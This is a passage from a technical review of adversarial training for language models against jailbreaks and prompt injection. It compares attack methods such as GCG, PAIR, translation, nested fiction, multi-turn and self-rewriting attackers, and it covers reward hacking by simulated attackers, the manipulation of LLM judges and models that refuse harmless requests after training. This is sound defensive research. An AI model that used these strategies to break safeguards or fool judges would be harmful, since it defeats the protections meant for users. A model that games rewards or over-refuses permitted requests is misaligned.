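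The rewordings did not improve robustness to GCG. GCG succeeded equally often against MixAT and CAT on Zephyr, and more often against MixAT on Llama 3 (22.5% compared with 7.5%). Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples removed most of this weakness, but raised training time for Zephyr from about two hours to 16 on one GPU, even with the search cut to 100 steps. The simulated attacks also needed updating as the model changed during training. When the developers instead computed them all in advance on the original Llama 3, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

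The PAIR figures need caution because two papers rank the models in opposite orders. Xhonneux and colleagues reported success rates of 10% against Zephyr with CAT and 40% against R2D2, while *MIXAT* reports 42.5% and 7.5% for the public versions of these models. With 40 requests per test, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two teams probably ran PAIR differently.

All of these methods still depend on the requests and rewordings the developer starts with. Distributional Adversarial Training, covered in the next section, tries to reduce this dependence by generating more varied prompts.

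### A theory of the transfer to text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why resistance to continuous perturbations that match no real text should protect a model against attacks written in real text. The explanation covers a very simple transformer and extends work by Fu and colleagues on the length of attack strings.

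Fu and Wang study a model that receives a prompt made of solved examples and one unsolved question. Each example is a vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ that depends linearly on it, and the model must infer the rule and apply it to the question. An embedding matrix $W^E$ converts each $x_i$ to $W^E x_i$. During training, the attacker shifts these embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. The real attacker changes the vectors $x_i$ themselves, in the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on the model's error against the real attacker, and the bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows.

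One way to see the connection is that a change $\delta$ to an input moves its embedding by $W^E\delta$, and

$$\lVert W^E\delta\rVert_2\le\sigma_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert_2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W^E$, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If $\sigma_{\max}=2$, an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.2, and an attacker with a radius of 0.2 has already covered it in training. This is a simplified picture and not their proof, but it suggests why large singular values make a model harder to protect. Their bound favors singular values that are neither very large nor very small.

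Fu and Wang turned this into a penalty on the variance of the singular values. In tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, adding the penalty to CAT improved the balance between robustness and usefulness. The result supports the theory's practical advice, though the penalty could also help for other reasons.

However, the theory leaves out the central difficulty, which is that text is discrete. The inputs in its model are continuous vectors, so the real attacker can also make small changes. With real tokens, the smallest possible change may be many times larger than $\varepsilon$. The proof also does not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request. It makes transfer to text more plausible but does not show how much transfer to expect.

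### Six trials against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, found no such benefit when they used embedding-space attacks to train a model against prompt injection. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each written injection and optimized them for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the injection. They then trained the model with DPO. The table compares three placements of the vectors with ordinary training on static text. Attack success is measured on six static templates, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

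| Placement of the vectors | Attack steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static text only) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six versions matched static text. More attack steps lowered the success rate at every placement but also lowered the MMLU-Pro score, which fell most when the vectors went between sentences.

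These results seem to conflict with the successes against jailbreaks, but the test may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues' static test did not show the benefit of training on strong written attacks, and they report no other attack test for the embedding-trained versions. Those versions might therefore have resisted adaptive attacks better than Meta-SecAlign did, though they would still have lost ability on MMLU-Pro.

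The difference between the tasks could also matter, although no experiment has isolated its effect. In a jailbreak, the whole request is harmful and the model should always refuse, so it can become more robust by becoming more cautious in general. The XSTest results suggest that CAT works partly in this way. In a prompt injection, the model has to ignore one instruction and follow another, and general caution doesn't help it distinguish the two.

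The loss is another possible cause. Xhonneux and colleagues found training unstable when they gave the reference model the attacked prompt, so they gave it the clean one. Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks only with standard DPO, not with the SecPO loss, which also gives the reference model the clean prompt. A lack of real text is a less likely cause, because Chen and colleagues placed their vectors inside written injections, much as MixAT's perturbations surround written rewordings. However, the injections came from a fixed template and were probably less varied than MixAT's rewordings.

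For now, the evidence better supports training on written attacks to defend against prompt injection. For jailbreaks, adding embedding attacks to written ones takes little compute and is useful, provided that the developer watches for over-refusal.

### The cost of an attacker that is too strong

The most extreme over-refusal appears in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests after latent adversarial training. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell less, from 94.8% to 55.2%. The Self-RedTeam versions of Llama and Qwen answered 94.8% and 96.4%, respectively.

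A plausible mechanism is that the attacker's allowed region grows large enough to include harmless requests. A model that learns to refuse everything within a certain distance of a harmful request will also refuse any harmless request within that distance. Deeper layers may place related requests closer together than the embedding table does, which would make the problem worse for latent attacks. Training on ordinary chats pushes the model back toward answering, but few of those chats resemble harmful requests. Self-RedTeam's attacker, by contrast, writes harmless requests that look suspicious, so its defender is trained to tell them apart from harmful ones.

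Such a severe collapse is probably avoidable. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. MixAT reports that the public version of that model answered 63.6% of requests on XSTest, while a version retrained for the paper answered 84.4%. However, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests to the retrained version, compared with 40.0% for the public one. MixAT also reports that latent training was hard to tune because small gains in robustness greatly reduced usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues had already warned that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size made a large difference.

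Attack strength seems to be part of the cause. Xhonneux and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.00125 to 0.3 on Gemma and found that larger values increased robustness but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Such scores can miss over-refusal, because the usual tests leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, almost the same as the undefended Zephyr, but answered only 30% of the simple, harmless requests in MixAT's tests.

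MixAT has the same trade-off. Llama 3 8B and the two larger Qwen models answered between 40% and 47% of XSTest requests after MixAT training, compared with 72% to 92% after training on rewordings alone. Developers can adjust the balance after training by scaling the small set of additional weights that stores MixAT's changes to the model. On Zephyr, scaling these weights to between half and full strength kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while going above full strength made the model refuse too much.

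## Creativity: attack strategies the simulation never tries

MixAT's simulated attacker rewords requests using 40 persuasion strategies, but a real attacker can use others. A defender may resist a strategy that was not in its training, as MixAT's defenders mostly did with PAIR, but it may also fail badly. The misspecification gap therefore depends partly on the simulated attacker's coverage, meaning how many strategies it tries out of those that would work on the defender. An attacker with wide coverage counts as creative here, even if people already know all its strategies.

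### Measuring the variety of attacks

Nobody has a complete list of attack strategies, so researchers measure the variety of an attacker's output instead. The crudest measure, Self-BLEU, counts the word sequences that attacks have in common. Embedding diversity compares the attacks' meanings by using a separate model to turn each attack into a vector. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors.

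Embedding distance can be a misleading measure of attack diversity, because the embeddings of attacks on different subjects are far apart even if the attacks use the same trick. A hundred harmful requests on different subjects would look varied even if they were all wrapped in the same story. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains an attacker for long conversations, therefore rewards variety in strategy separately from variety in content.

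Another approach is to sort attacks into known tactics and count them. If a share $p_i$ of the attacks uses tactic $i$, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

Four tactics used equally often give an effective number of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of attacks and the others for 1% each, the number is 1.2. Differences in subject and wording don't affect this measure, but it can't count a tactic that is missing from the list.

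Perplexity measures how improbable an attack's text is according to the model from which the attacker started. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely ones. Liu and colleagues found that the perplexity of a Llama attacker's attacks rose from 8.62 before Self-RedTeam training to 24.74 after it. They take this as evidence of novel strategies, but the evidence is weak because a model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, and odd wording raises perplexity as much as a new idea does.

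### Why trained attackers narrow

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They compared about 250 attacks from the end of this training with attacks from self-play on the same seeds. GPT-4o labeled each attack with its main tactic from a published list of 35.

| Main tactic | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the request in a detailed context | 86.3% | 27.6% |
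| Playing the request down | Not given | 29.8% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral purpose | Not given | 10.7% |
| Using coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The reward explains much of this difference. If the attacker uses tactic $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that tactic succeeds with probability $s_i$, the average reward is $\sum_i p_i s_i$, which is highest when every attack uses the most successful tactic. An attacker that maximizes this average would never use a tactic that works 59% of the time when another works 60% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning in general.

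If the attacker overuses a tactic, a defender that learns will get better at resisting it, and another tactic will work better. The attacker can then do best by mixing several tactics that work about equally well.

In self-play, five of the 35 tactics on the list still made up 99% of attacks. The sample comes from the last stage of training, so the defender may have trained against other tactics earlier. GPT-4o also labeled each attack with only one tactic, so the count misses attacks that combine several.

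The embedding results suggest that self-play mostly preserved variety the model already had. Liu and colleagues report that their self-play attackers were 17.8% more diverse than those trained against a fixed defender, but they were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained attacker.

More varied attacks did not always produce a more robust defender. Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its Qwen2.5-3B defender failed on 31.6% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, compared with 51.0% for the version with hidden reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the version without hidden reasoning did worse, failing on 37.3% compared with 31.8%. Removing the reasoning changes the defender as well as the attacker, so these results cannot isolate the effect of variety.

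### AdvGRPO and rewards for variety

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the range of attacks can narrow even when the defender learns too. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses separate attacker and defender models. The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker first trains against a fixed defender. The two models then take turns, each getting ten updates while the other stays frozen.

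Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to preserve variety by encouraging randomness in the attacker's choice of words. They trained three Qwen2.5-14B attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. The first had no such encouragement, the second received a bonus for high entropy (a measure of randomness), and the third used OPEFO, which rebalances the training updates to keep entropy steady. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per test goal.

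| | No addition | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered attack success by ten points and mostly changed the setting of the story. Without it, nearly every attack was framed as research for a thriller or crime novel. With it, some were framed as documentaries or training courses instead, but all still hid the request inside an innocent fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. Because GPT-4.1 stayed fixed, this experiment does not show how much variety a learning defender would have restored.

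The narrow attacks may have left the AdvGRPO defender weak against role-play jailbreaks. Training Qwen2.5-7B against the 14B attacker cut its failure rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, the same as AdvGame's. On DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result on DAN, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

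Using an untrained attacker would avoid the narrowing but give up most of the attacker's strength. With one message per attack, the untrained 14B model succeeded on 23.3% of a set of test goals against GPT-4.1, and the trained one on 79.1%. This gap may matter less to an attacker who can make many attempts. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites research in which trained reasoning models did better than their untrained versions with few attempts but worse with many. If attackers follow the same pattern, someone who keeps trying with an untrained model could find weaknesses that a trained simulated attacker misses.

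A more direct remedy is to reward new strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, found that attackers can earn ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stops growing. Its own attacker keeps a running record of strategies and earns a reward for attacks the record does not cover. CoFiBreak's attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method and cost about $24 per training run, but it relies on a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot add new ones as they emerge.

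### The limit set by a KL penalty

A KL penalty for drifting from the reference model also restricts how far an attacker can move toward unusual prompts. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the reference model writes prompt $x$, and $R(x)$ the reward for that prompt. The attacker chooses its own probabilities $\pi(x)$, which must add up to 1, to maximize

$$\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} .$$

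*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

$$R(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 .$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives the best attacker, which has the same form as AdvGame's best defender:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

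If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, no prompt can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times likelier than under the reference model. The same limit applies to the total probability of all prompts that use a given strategy. A strategy that appears in one in a million of the reference model's prompts can grow to at most 2.2% of attacks. If it appears in one in a trillion, a training run of a million attacks has at most about a 2% chance of trying it even once.

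The increase is usually much smaller than the limit, because easy attacks take up most of the probability. Suppose 1% of the reference model's prompts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. Then $Z$ is about 221, and each successful prompt becomes only about 100 times more likely. The one-in-a-million strategy, even if it always works, would make up one attack in 10,000. As the defender learns to resist the easy attacks, $Z$ falls and the rare attacks that still work become more likely. Training both players together can therefore widen coverage, but it still can't make any attack more than 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

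These numbers are for an exact optimum, which real training only approximates. AdvGRPO's attacker uses $\beta=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, but the algorithm rescales the rewards, so the limit is only a rough guide. Self-RedTeam uses $\beta=0.01$, so even with a reward range of 1, the limit would be $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, which rules out almost nothing. In practice, its attacker is more restricted by the fact that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the attacks the attacker happens to write.

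A weak KL penalty also lets the attacker narrow to fewer tactics. Suppose two tactics start out equally common, and every prompt using the first earns an average reward of 0.8, while every prompt using the second earns 0.5. At the optimum with $\beta=0.1$, the first tactic is 20 times as common as the second. With $\beta=0.01$, it is about $10^{13}$ times as common. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every output some probability and concludes that this prevents collapse, but a tactic with a probability of one in $10^{13}$ will never appear in training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small $\beta$ can push it toward a handful of outputs.

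Strengthening the penalty does not reliably help. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a penalty weight of $\beta=0.3$ preserved variety without hurting success on one reasoning task, where the reference model's answers were already varied. On another, the same setting cut the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier solutions.

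### Distributional Adversarial Training

Developers can also get varied prompts from a different kind of model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in adversarial training. Optimization error arises when the simulated attacker fails to find the worst change to a given training prompt. Data coverage error arises when the training prompts leave out kinds of prompts that people could send. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs embeddings, mainly addresses optimization error. A model may resist carefully optimized attacks and still answer a harmful request that is translated or rephrased in the past tense.

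Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), works backward from harmful replies. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce a reply to a prompt but not a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so Hu and colleagues give it the beginning of a harmful reply and have it generate prompts that could have led to that reply. They generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 most effective for each behavior. They then apply CAT to these 1,600 prompts.

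A theorem relates the quality of the diffusion model to the remaining error. Let $q(x|y)$ be the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful reply $y$, and $p(x|y)$ the diffusion model's version. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. Suppose the loss under attack always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the distance averages at most $\varepsilon$ over harmful replies. Then

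$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{true}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diffusion}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where each $\mathcal{R}$ is the average loss under attack with prompts from the distribution named. The proof starts with a single reply. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a share $\mathrm{TV}$ of the probability from some prompts to others, and each move changes the loss by at most $2M$. Averaging over replies gives the result.

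The theorem offers little protection against an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. If the diffusion model misses prompts that make up 1% of the true distribution, the average loss may hardly change, but an attacker can send only those prompts. Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$ without measuring it, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the bound holds for any model. They also train on the 16 most effective prompts instead of a random sample, so the theorem does not strictly describe their procedure.

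The experiments are more informative. The table shows attack success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests that were not in DAT's training data. The diffusion attack tries about 1,000 generated prompts per request and counts as successful if any of them works. "Any attack" also includes sending the plain request 1,000 times.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
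|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT protected the model against GCG but left 88% of requests open to prompts from the diffusion model. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations closed most of that weakness but left the model open to Best-of-N. DAT dealt with both fairly well. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT and on 75% with MixAT. DAT did not answer more harmless requests than CAT on either model. (Circuit Breakers' XSTest score is not comparable, because its training included XSTest.)

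Testing with the diffusion attack favors DAT because only DAT was trained on that kind of prompt. DAT and CAT did about equally well against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which neither method used in training. Hu and colleagues report no tests with translated or past-tense requests, the examples that motivated the work. DAT clearly fixes the weakness it targets, but its effect on other unfamiliar strategies is uncertain.

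Increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts, however, the rate was 61%, worse than with the single most effective one. A developer therefore needs prompts that are both varied and effective, not just a large number of strange ones.

### Leaving out whole conversations

Self-RedTeam's training also leaves out multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming, for example, splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and spreads them over a conversation. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for three model sizes, with PAIR as the single-turn comparison.

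| Defender | PAIR before | PAIR after | X-Teaming before | X-Teaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 76% | 66% |

The 7B model showed the smallest improvement against X-Teaming. That improvement amounts to only four of the 50 harmful behaviors tested, so it could be chance. But for all three models, training removed a smaller share of X-Teaming's successes than of PAIR's. Extra turns may not be the only reason, because X-Teaming also used GPT-4o to plan its attacks and tried ten plans per behavior, and the two tests used different judges.

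AdvGRPO gives a closer comparison, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same models as both single-turn and multi-turn attackers. Against GPT-4.1, the 7B attacker succeeded on 69.5% of HarmBench goals with one message and 84.5% with up to five. The 14B attacker's rate rose from 79.5% to 91.0%. The multi-turn attackers also had more training, since they started from the trained single-turn attackers. Despite the higher multi-turn success rates, Bullwinkel and colleagues used only single-turn attackers to train the defenders whose results they report.

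### Attackers that rewrite their own programs

An attacker might find strategies outside its original list by changing the program that generates its attacks. Gautam and colleagues' coding agent, AutoRISE, edits such a program, runs it for five minutes, reads a detailed account of what worked, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty, and coverage of different harms and target models.

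Gautam and colleagues compared three versions of the agent that differed in how much of the program they could edit. Each started with the same nine techniques and ran for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. An agent that could change only numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later rounds. One that could also add written templates averaged 64%, and one that could edit the whole program averaged 79%.

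Adding templates did little to increase variety. Each new template produced novel attacks for only a round or two, and embedding diversity stayed near 0.40 no matter how many templates the agent added. The agent with full access invented eight ways to combine techniques and learned to choose among them based on the type of harm. This is good evidence that a larger space of edits produces stronger attacks, although it comes from only one target model.

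The evidence on coverage is less encouraging. In Gautam and colleagues' main run against moderately robust models, three of the original techniques produced 90% of the successful attacks. In the run against two models that were more robust, the original techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and the agent invented two new ones that produced 97% of the successes. The agent looked for new strategies when the old ones failed, then concentrated on the few that worked, even though 40% of the score rewarded breadth.

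The harder targets led to attacks that also worked on other models. Prompts from that run succeeded 44.5% of the time against Grok 4 and 40.5% against Kimi K2.5, neither of which the agent had practiced on, compared with 21% and 23% for prompts from the easier run. The easier run's prompts did much better against GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of two of the models they were written for.

*RedDarwin* (2026) starts from a much larger repertoire of 47 published jailbreak methods, which it turns into programs that an agent can revise, combine or add to. This should make the attacker less likely to overlook a published strategy, but an agent that scores attacks mainly by success could still end up using only a few of them.

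A training game could counter that tendency by having the defender learn to resist each favored attack in turn. Gautam and colleagues suggest evolving attacks and defenses together, but they did not train a defender. Running one five-minute round before each of Self-RedTeam's 200 updates would add about 17 hours to a run that now takes two to four.

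## Goals: what the attacker is rewarded for

A simulated attacker pursues whatever it is rewarded for. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, that reward depends on a list of seed requests, a judge that scores the defender's replies, and a check that each attack keeps its seed's intent. A real attacker may want something that isn't on the list or that the judge cannot recognize.

### Seeds and the check on intent

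The seeds set the subjects of the attacks. Without a check on intent, the attacker could ignore the seed and send any prompt that produced a bad reply.

Self-RedTeam checks only loosely whether a rewritten prompt is faithful to its seed. WildGuard classifies the rewrite as harmful or harmless, and the attacker gains points if the label matches the seed's. An attacker that turned a request for malware into a request for a forged document would keep its points, because both requests are harmful. It can also give up these points if an unfaithful prompt gains more from other parts of the reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%, which suggests that the attacker was relying on unfaithful ones.

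AdvGame checks the meaning of each attack against that of its seed. For a harmful seed, the attacker's instructions require that any answer to the attack would also answer the seed, so the attacker cannot substitute a milder request. For a harmless seed, any answer to the seed must also answer the attack, so the attacker cannot add anything harmful. An unfaithful attack always loses to a faithful one, whatever reply it drew. The judge also compares the replies with the seed rather than the attack, so the attacker gains little by changing the subject.

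The attacker may also lack the skill to pursue the goal it is rewarded for. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both reward the attacker when the defender refuses harmless requests. After AdvGame training, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that are phrased like jailbreaks, but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough difficult harmless prompts for the defender to learn from. The gap between the two models was similar after Self-RedTeam training (98.4% for Qwen and 72.8% for Llama).

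### Zero-sum rewards and gibberish

Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because they would reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. Under AdvGame's scoring, gibberish is neither a good deflection of a harmful seed nor a helpful answer to a harmless one, so the attacker would win in both cases. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and they expect such a game to end far from its equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

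AdvGame instead swaps the two standards, rewarding the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. The table shows the effect for three replies to a harmful seed, using invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Deflection score | Compliance score | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
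| Harmful answer | 1 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker does best with gibberish. The AdvGame attacker does best with a harmful answer and gains nothing from gibberish.

Liu and colleagues base their case for zero-sum play on their equilibrium theorem, which requires the two players' safety rewards to be exactly opposed. If the attacker didn't gain from every unsafe reply, an unsafe reply could remain at equilibrium.

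The gibberish objection is weaker against the theorem's game than against a zero-sum version of AdvGame. In the theorem's game, gibberish would presumably count as safe but useless, so the attacker would rank it below a harmful reply but above a good answer. The attacker might still settle for gibberish once harmful replies became hard to get.

The game that Liu and colleagues actually trained has a different weakness. WildGuard labels only whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the defender answered a harmless request with gibberish, WildGuard would probably label the reply as neither, and the defender would get the full reward. The reward therefore does little to keep replies readable, so readability depends mainly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model and on the supervised examples of helpful answers.

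Swapping the standards also has a drawback. An attacker that isn't rewarded for causing gibberish has no incentive to look for inputs that produce it, so the defender gets no practice against people who want to make a model useless. Such people might use the attack described earlier, which keeps a reasoning model working until it hits its token limit.

No published experiment seems to change only this part of the reward. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a numerical score for each reply. Their rewards differ, but AdvGame also uses a different judge and separate models for the attacker and defender.

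| Defender | PAIR | GCG | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame with GRPO | 15.0% | 32.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame with GRPO | 7.6% | 9.4% | 45.6% |

AdvGame's version resisted PAIR much better on both models, but it did worse against GCG on Qwen and refused far more harmless requests on Llama. These results do not settle the argument about zero-sum rewards. Paulus and colleagues' best results came from a different method, which trains on comparisons between pairs of replies.

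### Attackers that exploit the score

An attacker can also raise its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The attack was meant to make the model output a particular phrase, and the score measured how probable that phrase was. The attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This earned a high score but did not test whether StruQ could resist an injection.

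Nasr and colleagues recommend scoring attacks with a measure as close to real success as possible and reading what the attacker writes. They checked their successful attacks by hand. Automatic checks also failed in their human competition, where some contestants had to appeal to human judges.

Reward hacking by the attacker makes a test's results inaccurate. In a training game, it also affects what the defender learns, because the defender trains against a harmless trick while the attacker neglects real weaknesses.

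AdvGame's training shows how easily this can go unnoticed. Its judge normally compares two replies side by side. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each reply separately and then picked the higher score, the training rewards looked better, but the Qwen defender's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion also produced higher rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking in both cases, though they do not claim that side-by-side comparison is always better. In the GRPO version, it improved safety but made the model less useful.

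Side-by-side judging is also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports successful attacks on language-model judges under both arrangements. The prompt template and the choice of judge model strongly affected how well a judge resisted the attacks.

### Jailbreaks that yield nothing useful

Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants a usable answer. Many judges check only whether the model refused. In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a translation attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed scoring each reply by

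$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but has a specificity of 0.25 and a convincingness of 0.25 scores only 0.25.

Souly and colleagues compared the scores of nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. The judge that searched for stock refusal phrases overestimated attack success by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own judge, run on GPT-4o mini, and HarmBench's classifier each overestimated it by 0.01.

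The choice of judge can still reverse the ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with refusal keywords, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks.

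| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final replies to the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They had no human labels for the rest, so the experiment does not show which judge was most accurate overall, but it suggests how much a judge could shape a simulated attacker. An attacker rewarded by the keyword judge would have reason to translate its requests, while one rewarded by Qwen3-30B would do better to use persuasion.

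A judge's errors are more likely to produce a false success when the attacker gets more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by keywords, compared with half when judged by Qwen3-30B.

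*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors using 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. One judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, and people then rated how far each one complied. The published counts imply that people considered only 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. On a balanced sample, four other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

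The sample was unusually difficult because it left out the obvious refusals that judges handle easily, so the same judges would be much more accurate on ordinary output. The labels also measured compliance rather than usefulness, so a confident but wrong answer could count as harmful. But an attacker rewarded by a judge will learn to elicit replies that the judge flags, which makes this sample quite close to what the judge would score in a training game.

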